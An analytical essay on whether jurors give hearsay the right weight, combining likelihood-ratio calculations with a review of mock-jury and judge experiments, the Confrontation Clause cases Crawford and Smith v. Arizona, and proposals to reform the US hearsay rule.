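A juror can discount hearsay and still overvalue it. Suppose the cashier's accusation, repeated by his manager, deserves half the weight of the cashier's own testimony. Jurors who give it three-quarters of the weight of his testimony overvalue it, and jurors who give it a quarter undervalue it, but an experiment would show both groups discounting the hearsay. To judge whether the discount is the right size, researchers also need an estimate of how much weight the statement deserved.

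Sevier concluded in 2015 that jurors discount hearsay "defensibly". In 2023, after his replications, he wrote that the discount "directly undermines" the policy behind the federal ban. The discount does undermine the view that jurors make no allowance for an absent declarant, but it doesn't refute the view that they make too little.

### Two ways to work out a fair discount

One possible benchmark is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose cashiers are right 90 percent of the time about whether a customer pocketed a watch. A cashier then reports a theft 90 times in 100 when there was one and 10 times in 100 when there wasn't, so a report of theft has a likelihood ratio of 9. Jurors can multiply this ratio by the odds of theft they would have given without the report. If the other evidence left theft and innocence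 equally likely, odds of 1 to 1 become 9 to 1, a 90 percent probability of theft.

Now suppose the manager testifies instead, and that he repeats the cashier's answer correctly 90 percent of the time and reverses it otherwise. His report is correct if neither man made a mistake (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or if both did and the second mistake cancelled the first (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). The total is 82 percent, so the likelihood ratio is 82 divided by 18, or about 4.6. Each further retelling of the same accuracy lowers the ratio again.

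| Who testifies | Likelihood ratio | Probability of theft, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| The cashier | 9 | 90% |
| The manager, who heard it from the cashier | 4.6 | 82% |
| The owner, who heard it from the manager | 3.1 | 76% |
| The co-owner, who heard it from the owner | 2.4 | 70% |

With each retelling, the ratio gets closer to 1, at which the statement favours neither side. It never falls below 1 as long as each person is more likely to repeat the answer than to reverse it. Garbling can therefore make an accusation worthless, but it can't turn it into evidence of innocence. Some participants in Sevier's 2015 robbery experiment may have counted triple hearsay against the prosecution, as their low guilt ratings suggest. If so, they needed a reason other than garbling, such as suspicion of a prosecutor who had no better evidence.

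The figures depend on how retellings go wrong. If a manager who had forgotten the answer guessed instead of reversing it, his report would be right 86 percent of the time and the ratio would be about 6.1. A real manager is more likely to drop the cashier's "I think" than to guess or reverse the answer, and the harm from that omission is harder to quantify.

Lawyers usually worry less about garbling than about what questioning the declarant would have revealed. Suppose the manager repeats everything perfectly, but declarants vary in reliability. Eighty percent of them are right 90 percent of the time, and the other 20 percent are right half the time. Jurors who can't tell which kind of declarant made the statement should expect it to be right 82 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5). The likelihood ratio is again about 4.6.

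A perfect cross-examination of the declarant would replace that 4.6 with either 9 or 1, because it would show the jurors which kind of witness he was. Real cross-examination is imperfect, so the right discount depends on how well it works. If it never exposed a useless witness, live testimony would also have a ratio of 4.6, and jurors would have no reason to prefer it to hearsay. If it exposed half of the useless witnesses, the witnesses it didn't expose would be right about 86 percent of the time, a ratio of 5.9. Posner, who thinks lawyers overrate cross-examination, should therefore expect the right discount to be smaller than most lawyers would.

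A prosecutor can also keep a weak witness out of court, so the declarants whose statements reach a jury second-hand are not a random selection. If parties withhold weak witnesses so often that half of all declarants are no more accurate than chance, an untested statement is right only 70 percent of the time, and its ratio falls to about 2.3. Sevier found that jurors trust a statement less when a lawyer has chosen to keep the declarant out of court, and this selection means they are right to do so.

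### Why a seven-point rating is not a probability

In Sevier's 2015 experiment, the average guilt rating fell by 1.17 points on a seven-point scale when a manager gave the eyewitness's account in the eyewitness's place. In the chain of retellings above, the same change roughly halves the likelihood ratio. Since the other evidence was the same in both versions, a fair discount based on that ratio would also roughly halve the odds of guilt.

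Whether 1.17 points is more or less than a halving of the odds depends on how much each point changes them. If each point changed the odds by a factor of 1.5, the participants cut them by a factor of 1.6, which is too little. If each point changed the odds by a factor of 3, they cut them by a factor of 3.6, which is too much. The ends of the scale meant "very unlikely" and "very likely", which is compatible with either factor.

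A one-point difference may also mean more at some parts of the scale than at others. Moving from 6 to 7 might take a juror from fairly confident to certain, while moving from 3 to 4 might reflect little change in confidence. Each participant also read only one version of the trial, so those who read hearsay had no live witness to compare it with. Some of them may have judged the manager's evidence by the standards of second-hand evidence. Ratings of how strong the evidence was are even harder to convert, because they don't measure how likely anything is.

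The ratings also depend on the other evidence in the case. If that evidence made theft three times as likely as innocence, the cashier's testimony would raise the probability of theft to 96 percent, and the manager's report would raise it to 93 percent. Jurors who correctly halved the weight of the accusation would therefore be almost as sure of the defendant's guilt as if they had heard the cashier testify. This may partly explain why, in Sevier's 2023 replication, guilt ratings fell much less than ratings of the evidence.

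An experiment that measured overvaluing directly would need statements whose accuracy the researchers know and jurors who answer with probabilities or bets. Kovera and colleagues met the first requirement, because they could check their witnesses' statements against the film the witnesses described. In a follow-up, researchers could ask jurors how likely each relayed detail is to be correct. If jurors answered 80 percent when only 65 percent of the details were correct, they would be overvaluing the hearsay, even if they answered 90 percent for the eyewitness.

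### More than twice its worth

Sevier concedes that jurors are not perfect judges of hearsay, but argues that the Federal Rules have never required perfect evaluation for evidence to be admitted. That is fair, though it raises the question of how badly jurors would have to misjudge a statement before excluding it made verdicts more accurate.

An unsigned article in the *Harvard Law Review* proposed an answer in 1980. Its author imagined a scale from 0, for evidence that deserves no belief, to 100, for evidence that deserves complete certainty. Excluding a statement has the same effect as valuing it at 0, so the error equals the statement's worth. Admitting it causes an error equal to the gap between its worth and the jury's assessment. Exclusion therefore reduces the error only if that gap is larger than the statement's worth, which happens only when jurors would value the statement at more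 than twice its worth.

Excluding a statement gives it zero weight. If it deserves a weight of 30 out of 100 and jurors would give it 61, they would overvalue it by 31, while exclusion undervalues it by 30, so exclusion is barely justified. If it deserves 51, jurors can't overvalue it by more than 49, so exclusion can't improve accuracy however gullible they are.

The gap matters only if it remains at the end of the trial, after the defence lawyer has questioned the manager, pointed out what he doesn't know, and reminded the jury in her closing speech that the cashier never appeared. The author also required the error to come from the declarant's absence. Jurors who don't realise that excitement can impair perception will make the same mistake about an excited witness who testifies in person, so the declarant's absence doesn't cause that mistake.

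The author thought that jurors would rarely value a statement at more than twice its worth, because they would have to miss a weakness that experts regard as serious enough to make the statement nearly useless. The author made one exception, for very poor evidence. Jurors might easily give 3 to a statement worth 1, but such a small error would hardly matter, and a judge could exclude the statement as a waste of time. The author concluded that courts should abolish the hearsay rules.

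The argument makes several assumptions that need checking, and its scale is easy to misread as the percentage of the time that evidence is right. On a yes-or-no question, a coin toss is right half the time and should score 0, so if the scale is even, a statement that is right 75 percent of the time scores 50. The manager's report, at 82 percent, would score 64. On this measure, a court aiming only at accuracy should admit it regardless of how jurors are likely to weigh it.

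Likelihood ratios give a similar result for the manager's report. The ratios of independent statements multiply, so two statements with ratios of 4.6 have a combined ratio of about 21. Valuing one such statement at twice its worth therefore means giving it a ratio of about 21, which is more than the cashier's own testimony should get. Jurors who completely forgot that the cashier was absent, and gave the report a ratio of 9, would still be closer to the right weight than jurors who never heard it.

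The same barely holds for double hearsay, where the limit, twice its worth, is a ratio of 9.6. It doesn't hold for triple hearsay, where the limit is 5.7, or for a pool of statements in which half the declarants are no more accurate than chance, where it is 5.4. If jurors treated those statements like live testimony, excluding the statements would bring jurors closer to giving them the right weight. The article's condition can therefore be met in realistic circumstances, but only if the hearsay is poor and jurors discount it very little.

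In most experiments with adult witnesses, jurors are far from that limit. Miene and colleagues' jurors gave the hearsay so little weight that it didn't detectably change their verdicts. The child abuse trials come closer to the limit, because jurors in several of them convicted as readily on an adult's report as on the child's testimony. These trials also involve the kind of hidden weakness that the 1980 author thought unlikely. Adults forget how many of a child's answers they prompted, and most jurors probably don't know this, though psychologists do.

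The article measured a statement's worth by the opinion of experts, meaning judges, lawyers and academics, because nobody at a trial knows the truth. This makes the condition easier to apply but less informative. Lawyers learn early in their careers that hearsay is suspect, and they may undervalue it. If they do, a jury that valued it correctly would seem to them to overvalue it.

A more serious weakness is that the argument treats all errors alike, although criminal courts are supposed to care more about convicting the innocent than about acquitting the guilty. Imagine 100 trials in which the other evidence puts the probability of guilt at 50 percent and the manager's report should raise it to 82 percent, so that 82 of the defendants are guilty. Suppose also that jurors convict only if they think the probability of guilt is at least 90 percent, which is the right threshold for people who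 think a wrongful conviction is nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal.

If the judges exclude the report, the jurors still put the probability of guilt at 50 percent and acquit everybody, including the 82 guilty defendants. If the judges admit it and the jurors discount it correctly, they put the probability at 82 percent and still acquit everybody. If the jurors don't discount it, they put the probability at 90 percent and convict everybody, including 18 innocent people. Each wrongful conviction counts as much as nine wrongful acquittals, so the 18 wrongful convictions outweigh the 82 wrongful acquittals by 162 to 82. Exclusion is better in this case, even though the jurors valued the report at well under twice its worth.

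This supports only part of the hearsay rule. In a civil case the two kinds of error usually count equally, so 18 mistakes would be better than 82. When a defendant offers hearsay to show that someone else committed the crime, the usual concern for the innocent is a reason to admit it, even if jurors will somewhat overvalue it. The current rule makes no such general distinction.

The article also examined the argument that courts should admit hearsay when they need it. The drafters of Rule 804 accepted this argument for declarants who had died. When there is little other evidence, the statement is more useful, but a jury that overvalues it also has little else to correct its mistake. Both the benefit and the danger shrink as other evidence is added, so need alone doesn't favour admission. A court would have to know whether the benefit or the danger shrinks faster, and the author found that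 nobody had tried to show this.

### How far do the experiments carry over to trials?

Mock jurors know that their verdict won't send anyone to prison. Bermant, McGuire and colleagues (1974) argued in *Logic of Simulation in Jury Research* that research on mock juries might not be a useful basis for understanding real juries.

The main reply came 25 years later, in Bornstein's *The Ecological Validity of Jury Simulations* (1999). It reviewed 26 studies that compared students with other adults, some of whom came from voter lists or had been called for jury duty. The two groups reached different verdicts in only five of the studies, and students were usually more lenient.

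Leniency would not matter much for research on hearsay, because a lenient juror is lenient in every version of the trial. It would matter more if students discounted hearsay by a different amount from other people. Bornstein's review is mostly reassuring here too, since the factors researchers varied affected students and non-students in the same way in 24 of the 26 studies. In one exception, which concerned eyewitnesses, people with jury experience paid more attention than students did to whether a weapon was present and whether the witness had looked through mugshot books, but the groups did not differ in their response to eight other factors.

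A study, especially a small one, can miss a real difference between students and older adults. Even if the two groups react alike to pretrial publicity or an insanity defence, they may react differently to hearsay. But the sample is probably not the weakest part of the research. Sevier's online participants were adults with an average age of about 40, and they discounted hearsay as students had.

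The participants in Sevier's two 2023 theft experiments were also unusually well educated. At least 80 percent had a bachelor's degree, far more than in the American population. Sevier also dropped more than a fifth of the people he recruited because of their answers to comprehension and attention checks. That makes sense in a study of how people react to hearsay, since someone who didn't notice the hearsay can't react to it, but it is a problem for claims about how competent jurors are. Courts don't remove every juror who loses track of who said what to whom, and those jurors may be the ones who forget to discount hearsay.

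Bornstein found little evidence that the way researchers present a trial changes the results. Hearsay may be an exception, because a written summary reduces both the cashier's testimony and the manager's report to a few lines of text, and the live witness loses much of what distinguishes him from a declarant. A summary could make the discount look smaller or larger than it would be in court, depending on how the cashier would have come across. In Ross and colleagues' child abuse experiments, the videotaped trial and the written one gave opposite results, which is a reason for caution. Bornstein also found that most simulations published in the first twenty years of *Law and Human Behavior*, a leading journal in the field, used students and written trials, and that their methods had become less realistic over time.

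Real jurors also talk to each other before they decide. If one juror points out that nobody asked the cashier about his eyesight, the other eleven hear it too. Discussion could also spread a mistake, for example if a confident juror vouches for the manager. Devine, Clayton and colleagues reviewed 206 studies of deliberating juries published between 1955 and 1999, and found that the strength of the evidence and the presence of inadmissible evidence both consistently affected decisions. Deliberation therefore doesn't cancel the influence of what jurors have heard. It is less clear whether deliberation would enlarge or reduce the discount for hearsay, because most experiments on adult hearsay asked people to decide alone.

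Verdicts can understate or overstate how much jurors discount hearsay. A juror who needs to be 90 percent sure of guilt to convict will convict at 91 or 99 percent and acquit at 89. A small discount could therefore change many verdicts in a close case, even though a large one might change none in a strong case.

Small groups make the problem worse. *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, a 2005 study of sitting judges by Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, calculated what one of its own experiments could have detected with about 46 people in each group. The experiment had an 87 percent chance of finding a true difference of 30 percentage points, a 57 percent chance for 20 points, and only a 21 percent chance for 10. Sevier's 2015 robbery experiment had about 37 people in each group, and the conviction rate was roughly 14 points lower with single hearsay than with live testimony. An experiment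 of that size will often miss such a difference. A hearsay study that reports no effect on verdicts is therefore weak evidence that jurors ignored the hearsay or treated it like live testimony.

In a real trial, lawyers would also attack the hearsay, but in some of the experiments no one did. Jurors who discount hearsay without prompting would probably discount it more after the defence lawyer listed everything she couldn't ask the cashier. The discount in real trials may therefore be larger than in the experiments, and possibly too large. But the prosecutor would choose the most impressive person available to repeat the remark, and would have an innocent explanation ready for the cashier's absence.

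More realistic studies would help establish how much jurors discount hearsay in court, but not whether they discount it by the right amount. Even a recording of real jurors discussing real hearsay would not show whether the declarant was correct. A mock trial has an advantage here, because researchers can stage the event the declarant describes and know what happened.

### What defenders of the rule can reply

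The experiments don't measure whether the discount is large enough, so they neither refute nor support the belief that jurors overvalue hearsay. Sevier thinks the burden of proof should fall on the rule, whose drafters cited no research. A defender might answer that an old rule deserves some deference until the evidence against it is better. How persuasive that is depends on how much useful evidence the rule keeps out, which varies by the kind of hearsay.

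A better reply is that the right discount depends on facts that jurors don't have. They may know that the cashier was absent, but not how often an absent cashier's account would have failed under questioning. If the true proportion is half and they assume a fifth, they will treat a ratio of 2.3 as 4.6, even though their reasoning from that assumption is sound.

But that is a mistake about an average, and it has to be very large before excluding the statement makes verdicts more accurate. In this example, the jurors value the statement at just under twice its worth. Lies would also have to be common before untested statements became worthless. If honest declarants are right 90 percent of the time and liars always accuse the wrong person, about 44 percent of declarants would have to be lying before the average statement was no better than a coin toss.

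Defenders of the rule can also point out that researchers write the hearsay in experiments, while lawyers choose it in trials. If courts dropped the rule, lawyers could deliberately offer statements that sound more reliable than they are. A discount suited to the hearsay that courts admit now might then be too small. Experiments in which researchers supply a single fixed statement can't answer this reasonable worry. To test it, researchers would have to let people playing the lawyers choose among statements of known accuracy, and then measure how far the jurors adjusted.

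### Would judges do better?

If jurors couldn't be trusted with hearsay, courts might let judges weigh it instead. Many lawyers assume judges are better at this. Wistrich and colleagues quote courts that presume a judge has disregarded inadmissible evidence unless there is some sign otherwise, and they cite a manual for federal judges that contains the same presumption.

There are reasons to expect judges to be better than jurors at disregarding inadmissible evidence. Judges tend to be better educated, they understand why the law excludes some evidence, and they have practice in basing decisions on the official record. But they also see far more inadmissible material, because they have to read it to exclude it, and they may be overconfident about their ability to put it out of their minds. Most trial judges also decide alone, so no colleague will object if they fail to disregard it.

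Wistrich and colleagues tested 265 judges at five judicial conferences in the United States. The judges read short cases and ruled on each. Some also read information they were legally required to ignore. The study used seven kinds of such information, including a plaintiff's criminal record and conversations protected by attorney-client privilege, but none was hearsay.

In one case, a company's truck had hit a schoolteacher, who lost his right arm. The company admitted fault, and the judges had to decide how much to award him for pain and suffering. The materials reminded every judge that settlement talks were inadmissible. Some judges learned that the teacher had demanded $10 million in those talks. They awarded $2.21 million on average, compared with $808,000 from judges who saw no figure. In another version, the demand was $175,000, and judges who learned of it awarded $612,000 on average,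 compared with almost $1.4 million from those who saw no figure.

A sentencing case shows more clearly how this happens. A man convicted of possessing methamphetamine had agreed to help the prosecutors, who promised not to use what he told them against him. He then revealed that he had helped his cousin make the drug, and that the cousin's 15-year-old girlfriend often tried it out for them. The prosecutors used this to ask for a longer sentence anyway. Thirteen of 15 judges correctly refused, but the information still influenced their sentences. Only 6 of the 13 gave the minimum of 78 months, and the 13 averaged 85.9 months. Among 13 other judges who had not read about the girlfriend, 12 gave exactly 78 months and one gave less.

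The judges did better on other tasks. When they had to decide whether a police officer had enough reason to search a car, knowing that the search had turned up drugs and a gun made almost no difference. Of the judges who knew, 28 percent approved the search, compared with 24 percent of those who didn't. They also ignored a confession that the police had obtained after the suspect asked for a lawyer. Criminal courts deal with both problems all the time, which may be relevant. But the groups in the search experiment were small, so it could have missed a modest effect.

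These experiments share many of the weaknesses of research on jurors. The judges read brief written cases, no real party stood to gain or lose, and the sentencing result depends on fewer than thirty people. The experiments also tested whether judges can ignore information, which is a different skill from giving it the right weight, so a judge who can't ignore the cashier's remark may still have a sound idea of how far to trust it.

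Stephan Landsman and Richard Rakos published a more useful, direct comparison of judges and jurors in 1994. They gave 88 judges and 104 volunteers from a jury pool the same written summary of a lawsuit over a defective product. Some also read about safety measures the manufacturer had taken after the accident, evidence that another judge had ruled inadmissible. According to Bornstein, the judges and the volunteers did not differ in their verdicts, and the ruling on the potentially biasing material affected them similarly. Wistrich and colleagues call the study helpful but preliminary, noting that it covered only one kind of evidence and that judges might have found the information easier to ignore if they had excluded it themselves.

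Neither study suggests that judges are worse than jurors. Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* quotes a review by Steblay and colleagues that describes the effect of inadmissible evidence on jurors who have been told to disregard it as "small" but "quite robust". The settlement demands changed the judges' awards by a factor of more than two, but the two results are not comparable because a sum of money with no obvious right answer is easier to shift than a verdict.

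If judges are subject to some of the same influences as jurors, their opinion of what a statement is worth can't stand in for the truth, and the 1980 article's use of it as a benchmark looks less secure. When a jury disagrees with the judge about the cashier's remark, the jury might be overvaluing it or the judge might be undervaluing it. Only an independent check on what the cashier saw could show which.

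## If jurors discount hearsay, what other reasons are there to exclude it?

Even if jurors gave hearsay exactly the weight it deserved and reached the correct verdict, a defendant could complain that the court had convicted him on the word of someone who never had to face him. Exclusion might also help control lawyers and witnesses. A lawyer who can use hearsay has less reason to bring a better witness to court, and a witness who testifies "he told me" might have invented the conversation.

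### The right to confront an accuser

The Sixth Amendment gives criminal defendants in the United States the right to confront the witnesses against them. For more than twenty years this right did little to keep out hearsay, because *Ohio v. Roberts* (1980) allowed courts to admit an unavailable witness's statement if it seemed reliable enough. A statement passed this test if it fell within a "firmly rooted hearsay exception" or had "particularized guarantees of trustworthiness", according to the official summary of *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), the decision that replaced the test.

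Michael Crawford stabbed a man who had allegedly tried to rape his wife, Sylvia. At his trial, the prosecution played the jury a recording of her statement to the police, although he had no opportunity to cross-examine her. Washington's Court of Appeals thought her statement contradicted his account, but the state supreme court thought the two accounts overlapped, because both were ambiguous about whether the man had drawn a weapon. It treated this shared ambiguity as a sign of reliability and upheld the conviction.

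The US Supreme Court reversed. It held that confrontation is the only sign of reliability that satisfies the Constitution when a statement is "testimonial", so a judge's opinion that the statement is trustworthy is not enough. If the declarant doesn't testify, the prosecution can use such a statement only if he is unavailable and the defendant had an earlier chance to cross-examine him.

The Court took the word "testimonial" from the amendment's reference to "witnesses", meaning people who bear testimony. It contrasted an accuser who makes a formal statement to government officers with a person who makes a casual remark to an acquaintance. The federal government had urged the Court to draw such a line, and the Department of Justice's brief in *Crawford v. State of Washington* gave earlier testimony, affidavits and confessions to the police as examples of testimonial statements. In *Davis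 v. Washington* (2006), the Court added that answers to police questions are not testimonial if the questioning is mainly meant to help the police deal with an ongoing emergency.

In the watch case, the cashier's remark to his manager is probably not testimonial, but a signed statement to the police would be. The confrontation right would therefore exclude the signed statement and leave the remark to the ordinary hearsay rule. This result makes more sense if the right is a limit on the state than if it exists only to remove unreliable evidence, since people may take more care over a statement they have to sign. Officials who collect accusations should not be able to use them while keeping the accusers out of court, as the Crown did when it tried Raleigh.

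The confrontation right is a good reason to exclude some hearsay, but it doesn't justify the whole rule. It protects only criminal defendants, and only from testimonial statements. It gives no reason to exclude hearsay from a civil lawsuit, or to stop a defendant from offering hearsay that someone else committed the crime. A legislature could abolish the hearsay rule and leave the confrontation right intact. The drafters of the federal rules considered this possibility in 1972 and, as Sevier notes, called the resulting split between civil and criminal evidence "an undesirable development". Uniform rules are convenient, but that doesn't explain why a civil court should exclude useful evidence.

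### Can another expert answer for the absent one?

Prosecutors have often tried to use laboratory results without calling the analyst who ran the tests. *Smith v. Arizona* (2024) summarises the Supreme Court's earlier rulings on this. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), prosecutors offered certificates stating that a substance was cocaine, and the Court held that the defendant had a right to cross-examine the analysts who prepared them. In *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), it held that prosecutors could not present one analyst's written findings through another analyst.

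In Smith's case in Arizona, an analyst named Rast tested the suspected drugs but did not testify. A second expert, Longoni, used her notes and report to give his own opinion about what the substances were. According to Criminal Legal News' *SCOTUS Announces Confrontation Clause Prohibits Expert Witness*, the Arizona Court of Appeals reasoned that Rast's findings were admitted only to explain the basis of Longoni's opinion, not as evidence that they were true.

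The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning. If Rast had tested the wrong sample, her notes would not support Longoni's opinion. The Court held that when an absent analyst's statements support an expert's opinion only if they are true, they come into evidence for their truth. All nine justices voted to set aside the Arizona decision, but SCOTUSblog's *Smith v. Arizona* (2024) records that some did not join all of Justice Kagan's reasoning. The Court sent the case back to Arizona without deciding whether Rast's statements were testimonial, which the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS addresses half of the Confrontation Clause analysis on substitute expert testimony* (2024) describes as the other half of the test.

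Longoni could explain how a laboratory ought to test a sample, but he could not say from his own knowledge what Rast had done with this one. An analyst who tests hundreds of samples a year, however, may remember nothing about any of them, and cross-examining her would then reveal little more than her notes do. If accuracy were all that mattered, a court might reasonably excuse her from testifying. But the defendant's right to question her does not depend on whether doing so is likely to be useful.

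### What does the public object to?

The fairness argument might justify a wider rule if people thought it unfair to use hearsay against anybody, including someone being sued. Sevier (2016), in *Popularizing Hearsay*, tested whether people think this. He recruited 321 people online to read about a man whose co-worker had confessed to a conspiracy and implicated him. In half the versions, the two men had allegedly plotted to assassinate a state senator, and the case went to a criminal trial. In the rest, they had allegedly planned to get their boss fired by planting drugs in his office, and the company held its own hearing.

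The co-worker's account was either a written confession, live testimony without cross-examination, or live testimony with cross-examination. Participants used seven-point scales to rate their satisfaction with the proceeding, its fairness, and its ability to reach an accurate verdict.

| | Written confession | Live, not cross-examined | Live, cross-examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 4.33 | 4.73 | 5.15 |
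| Fairness | 4.13 | 4.55 | 5.16 |
| Accuracy | 4.41 | 4.55 | 5.35 |

Sevier concluded that concern about fairness explained all of the dissatisfaction with hearsay and concern about accuracy explained none of it. The claim about accuracy does not fit his figures. The accuracy rating was 0.94 points higher for the cross-examined witness than for the written confession, almost as large a difference as in the fairness rating (1.03). He reports no relationship between the form of the evidence and perceived accuracy, but his test statistic (3.82) would normally indicate a statistically significant one.

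The results for the witness whom nobody cross-examined fit his theory better. Having the co-worker testify in person hardly changed the accuracy rating, but it raised the fairness rating by 0.42 points. Perhaps people think an accuser should have to appear in person even if nobody questions him. But Sevier reports no separate test of the 0.42-point difference. Judging by the published averages and spreads, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 9 times in 100.

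His second experiment isolated the effect of the accuser's presence. He had 164 people read two versions of Raleigh's trial in random order. In one, the Crown relied on the fellow plotter's confession, and in the other, the plotter testified but nobody cross-examined him. Participants thought the trial was significantly fairer when he appeared (3.54 against 3.00), but not significantly better at reaching the truth (2.85 against 2.63). The article gives the same average and spread for satisfaction with the live version as for its fairness, so one of those figures may be a copying error.

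Sevier then asked the participants who disliked the hearsay trial to explain why. Assistants who did not know his hypothesis sorted the answers, and 79 percent were about fairness to the defendant. When he made participants choose between fairness and accuracy, 70 percent chose fairness.

Fairness and accuracy are hard to separate by sorting people's words. One sample answer in the fairness category was an objection to "unfounded accusations", which are unfair largely because they may be false. Another participant wanted cross-examination to see whether the accuser's story made sense, and the assistants put that answer under accuracy.

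The 2023 replication, which also used Raleigh's trial, has the same difficulty. Sevier analysed answers from 122 people. Of those who read the hearsay version, 90.2 percent were dissatisfied with the trial, compared with 52.5 percent of those who read that the accuser had testified and stood up to cross-examination. Sevier calculated that 57 percent of hearsay's effect on satisfaction went through perceived fairness and 13 percent through perceived accuracy. This time he did find that hearsay made people more worried about accuracy. He also reports that the great majority of dissatisfied participants in the hearsay group complained about the lack of cross-examination, which he takes as support for the fairness explanation. The complaint fits either explanation, since questioning an accuser shows the defendant respect and may also expose a lie.

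The questions about fairness and satisfaction are also very similar. Someone who dislikes a trial for any reason is likely to call it unfair, so fairness ratings would predict satisfaction well even if fairness weren't the cause. The experiments show that people dislike seeing a defendant convicted on an absent accuser's word, but they are weaker evidence that this dislike has little to do with accuracy.

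Stephan Landsman and Richard Rakos suggested that hearsay might make trials look unfair even if jurors judged it well. Kovera and colleagues thought this worry might be unwarranted, because only poor hearsay made jurors in their 1992 experiment less satisfied with the evidence.

The two sets of results may be compatible, because people may accept hearsay as a supplement to live testimony and still object to a conviction that rests on it. All of the jurors in the study by Kovera and colleagues also watched a witness who claimed to have been at the meetings in question, while in Sevier's Raleigh experiments the absent plotter's accusation was essentially the whole case. Kovera and colleagues also asked whether the evidence was sufficient and appropriate, not whether the hearing was fair to the lawyer accused of misconduct.

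### Can public opinion justify the rule?

Sevier argues that courts need the public to regard their decisions as legitimate, and that legitimacy depends heavily on fair procedure. He cites a 1990 study by Allan Lind and colleagues in which people had to complete demanding tasks set by somebody else. Even those who could give their opinion only afterwards, knowing it would change nothing, were more satisfied than those who had no chance to give it.

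That is good evidence that people value having a say for its own sake. But Lind's participants judged how somebody had treated them, while Sevier's judged how a court had treated a stranger in a story. Defendants might care more about confronting an accuser than Sevier's readers do, or they might care mostly about the verdict.

A more serious problem is that Sevier compared hearsay with live testimony, which everybody would prefer. When the declarant has died, the court has to choose between hearsay and no evidence from that witness. None of Sevier's participants read about a trial in which the judge excluded a dead witness's account and the jury acquitted, and they might have been even less satisfied with that outcome. Until somebody runs that comparison, public opinion supports making accusers testify when they can, but it is not clear that it supports excluding their statements when they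 can't.

Popularity is also a weak reason for a rule of evidence. Even if most people were content to see an unpopular defendant convicted on anonymous letters, he would still have a right to know who wrote them. The better argument is that a person who helps send someone to prison should have to make the accusation openly and answer for it. Surveys can show whether people share this principle, but not whether it is correct or how to weigh it against a victim's interest in seeing a guilty attacker convicted.

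### Excluding only accusations

Sevier proposes a new rule based on the principle. It would exclude "accusatory" hearsay, meaning an out-of-court statement that intentionally implicates one of the parties in wrongdoing, whether or not the speaker expected anyone to use it in court. Judges would normally admit all other relevant hearsay, unless they found it unduly prejudicial in a particular case. The rule would apply in civil cases too.

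He tried out the distinction in a pilot study with 201 participants, 124 of whom he included in the analysis. They read about a man on trial for murder after an alleged drug deal in a deserted part of an upscale shopping mall, and then rated how fair and legitimate the trial was. The average ratings differed with the prosecution's main evidence:

- 4.66 when the defendant's brother-in-law testified that he had seen the shooting;
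- 3.38 when a detective testified that the brother-in-law had come to the police station and accused the defendant;
- 3.44 when an informant testified that the brother-in-law had told him the same thing in confidence;
- 5.09 when a phone company employee presented a report, which he had not prepared himself, showing that the defendant's phone had been near the mall.

Both second-hand accusations scored significantly lower than the phone report, which did not differ significantly from live testimony. The two accusations had almost the same score, although only the one made at the police station was testimonial. Participants therefore did not seem to make the distinction that the Supreme Court made in *Crawford*.

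They may not have been responding to the accusation either. The phone report came from a company with no stake in the case, while the brother-in-law had been at the scene and might have been the killer himself, so anyone who cared only about accuracy would also have been more comfortable with the phone report. A better test would have kept the same speaker and changed what he said, for example by having the brother-in-law tell the informant only that the defendant had left home at nine that morning.

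The proposal would exclude some evidence that courts now admit. The cashier's shout of "He's got the watch!" accuses the customer of theft, so the manager could not repeat it. An emergency operator could no longer repeat a caller's report that her husband was attacking her. Sevier recognises the difficulty and suggests there might be narrow exceptions for people who have died and for victims of domestic violence. Those exceptions would weaken one of his main arguments for the proposal, that it would remove the current rules' long list of exceptions.

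The proposal does have one clear advantage, which is that it would usually let a defendant offer a statement that somebody else committed the crime, because the person accused is usually not a party to the case. The current rule often excludes such statements, even though admitting them would not deny the defendant the chance to face an accuser.

### Making lawyers bring the declarant

The law professor Dale Nance argued in *The Best Evidence Principle* (1988) that many rules of evidence make more sense as controls on lawyers than as protection against foolish jurors. He thought a party should present the best evidence reasonably available to it. So if the cashier lives around the corner, a court should exclude the manager's report of what the cashier said because the prosecutor could have called the cashier, not because the jury would misjudge it.

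Richard Friedman, another law professor, analysed the choice as a game between the two sides in *Toward a Partial Economic, Game-Theoretic Analysis of Hearsay* (1992). When the declarant is available, a ruling on hearsay largely decides which side has to produce him. The party that wants to use the statement must bring him if the court excludes it, while the other side must find him to question him if the court admits it.

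Suppose, for example, that the store sues the customer for the price of a $5,000 watch. The store has a 40 percent chance of winning without the cashier's account and a 60 percent chance if the manager repeats it. Testimony from the cashier himself would make the chance 70 percent if he is a good witness and 40 percent if questioning discredits him. The store knows which kind of witness he is and can bring him to court for $200, while the customer would have to spend $2,000 to trace him.

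If the court excludes hearsay, the store will bring a cashier who is a good witness, because spending $200 raises the expected value of its claim by $1,500. It won't bring a bad witness, so the jury will hear nothing from him. If the court admits hearsay, the store will still bring a good witness, since his testimony is worth $500 more in person than second-hand. But if the cashier is a bad witness, the store will send the manager instead and gain $1,000. The customer could cancel this gain by bringing the cashier to court, but he won't spend $2,000 to save $1,000. In this example, exclusion keeps out only evidence that would have failed under questioning.

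The result depends on who can produce the declarant more cheaply. If the cashier were the customer's cousin, the customer could call him as a witness for almost nothing, and the court could safely admit the manager's report. In criminal cases, though, the confrontation right puts the burden of producing the declarant on the prosecution, so a defendant does not have to find and call his own accusers.

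Jurors' suspicion could have the same effect as exclusion. If jurors realised that the store was hiding the cashier, the manager's report would not help the store. Sevier's mock jurors distrusted a party that shielded a declarant from questioning, but they knew, or could easily guess, what the party was doing. Real jurors often can't tell whether an absent witness is in hiding, in hospital or inconvenient to call. This is a stronger reason for exclusion than any general claim that jurors are gullible, because even a rational juror can't take account of a motive he doesn't know about.

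As a defence of the present US rule, however, the argument has a serious weakness, because the rule often fails to give lawyers an incentive to produce the declarant. The twenty-three exceptions in Rule 803 let a party use a statement even if the declarant is available to testify. The ban can also exclude the words of a dead person, whom no incentive can bring to court. Nance's principle supports a different rule, under which a party could use hearsay if it could not reasonably produce the declarant, and would otherwise have to call him. Routine records would still need special treatment, because a clerk who made a thousand entries last year is unlikely to remember any of them, and the record is better evidence than her testimony.

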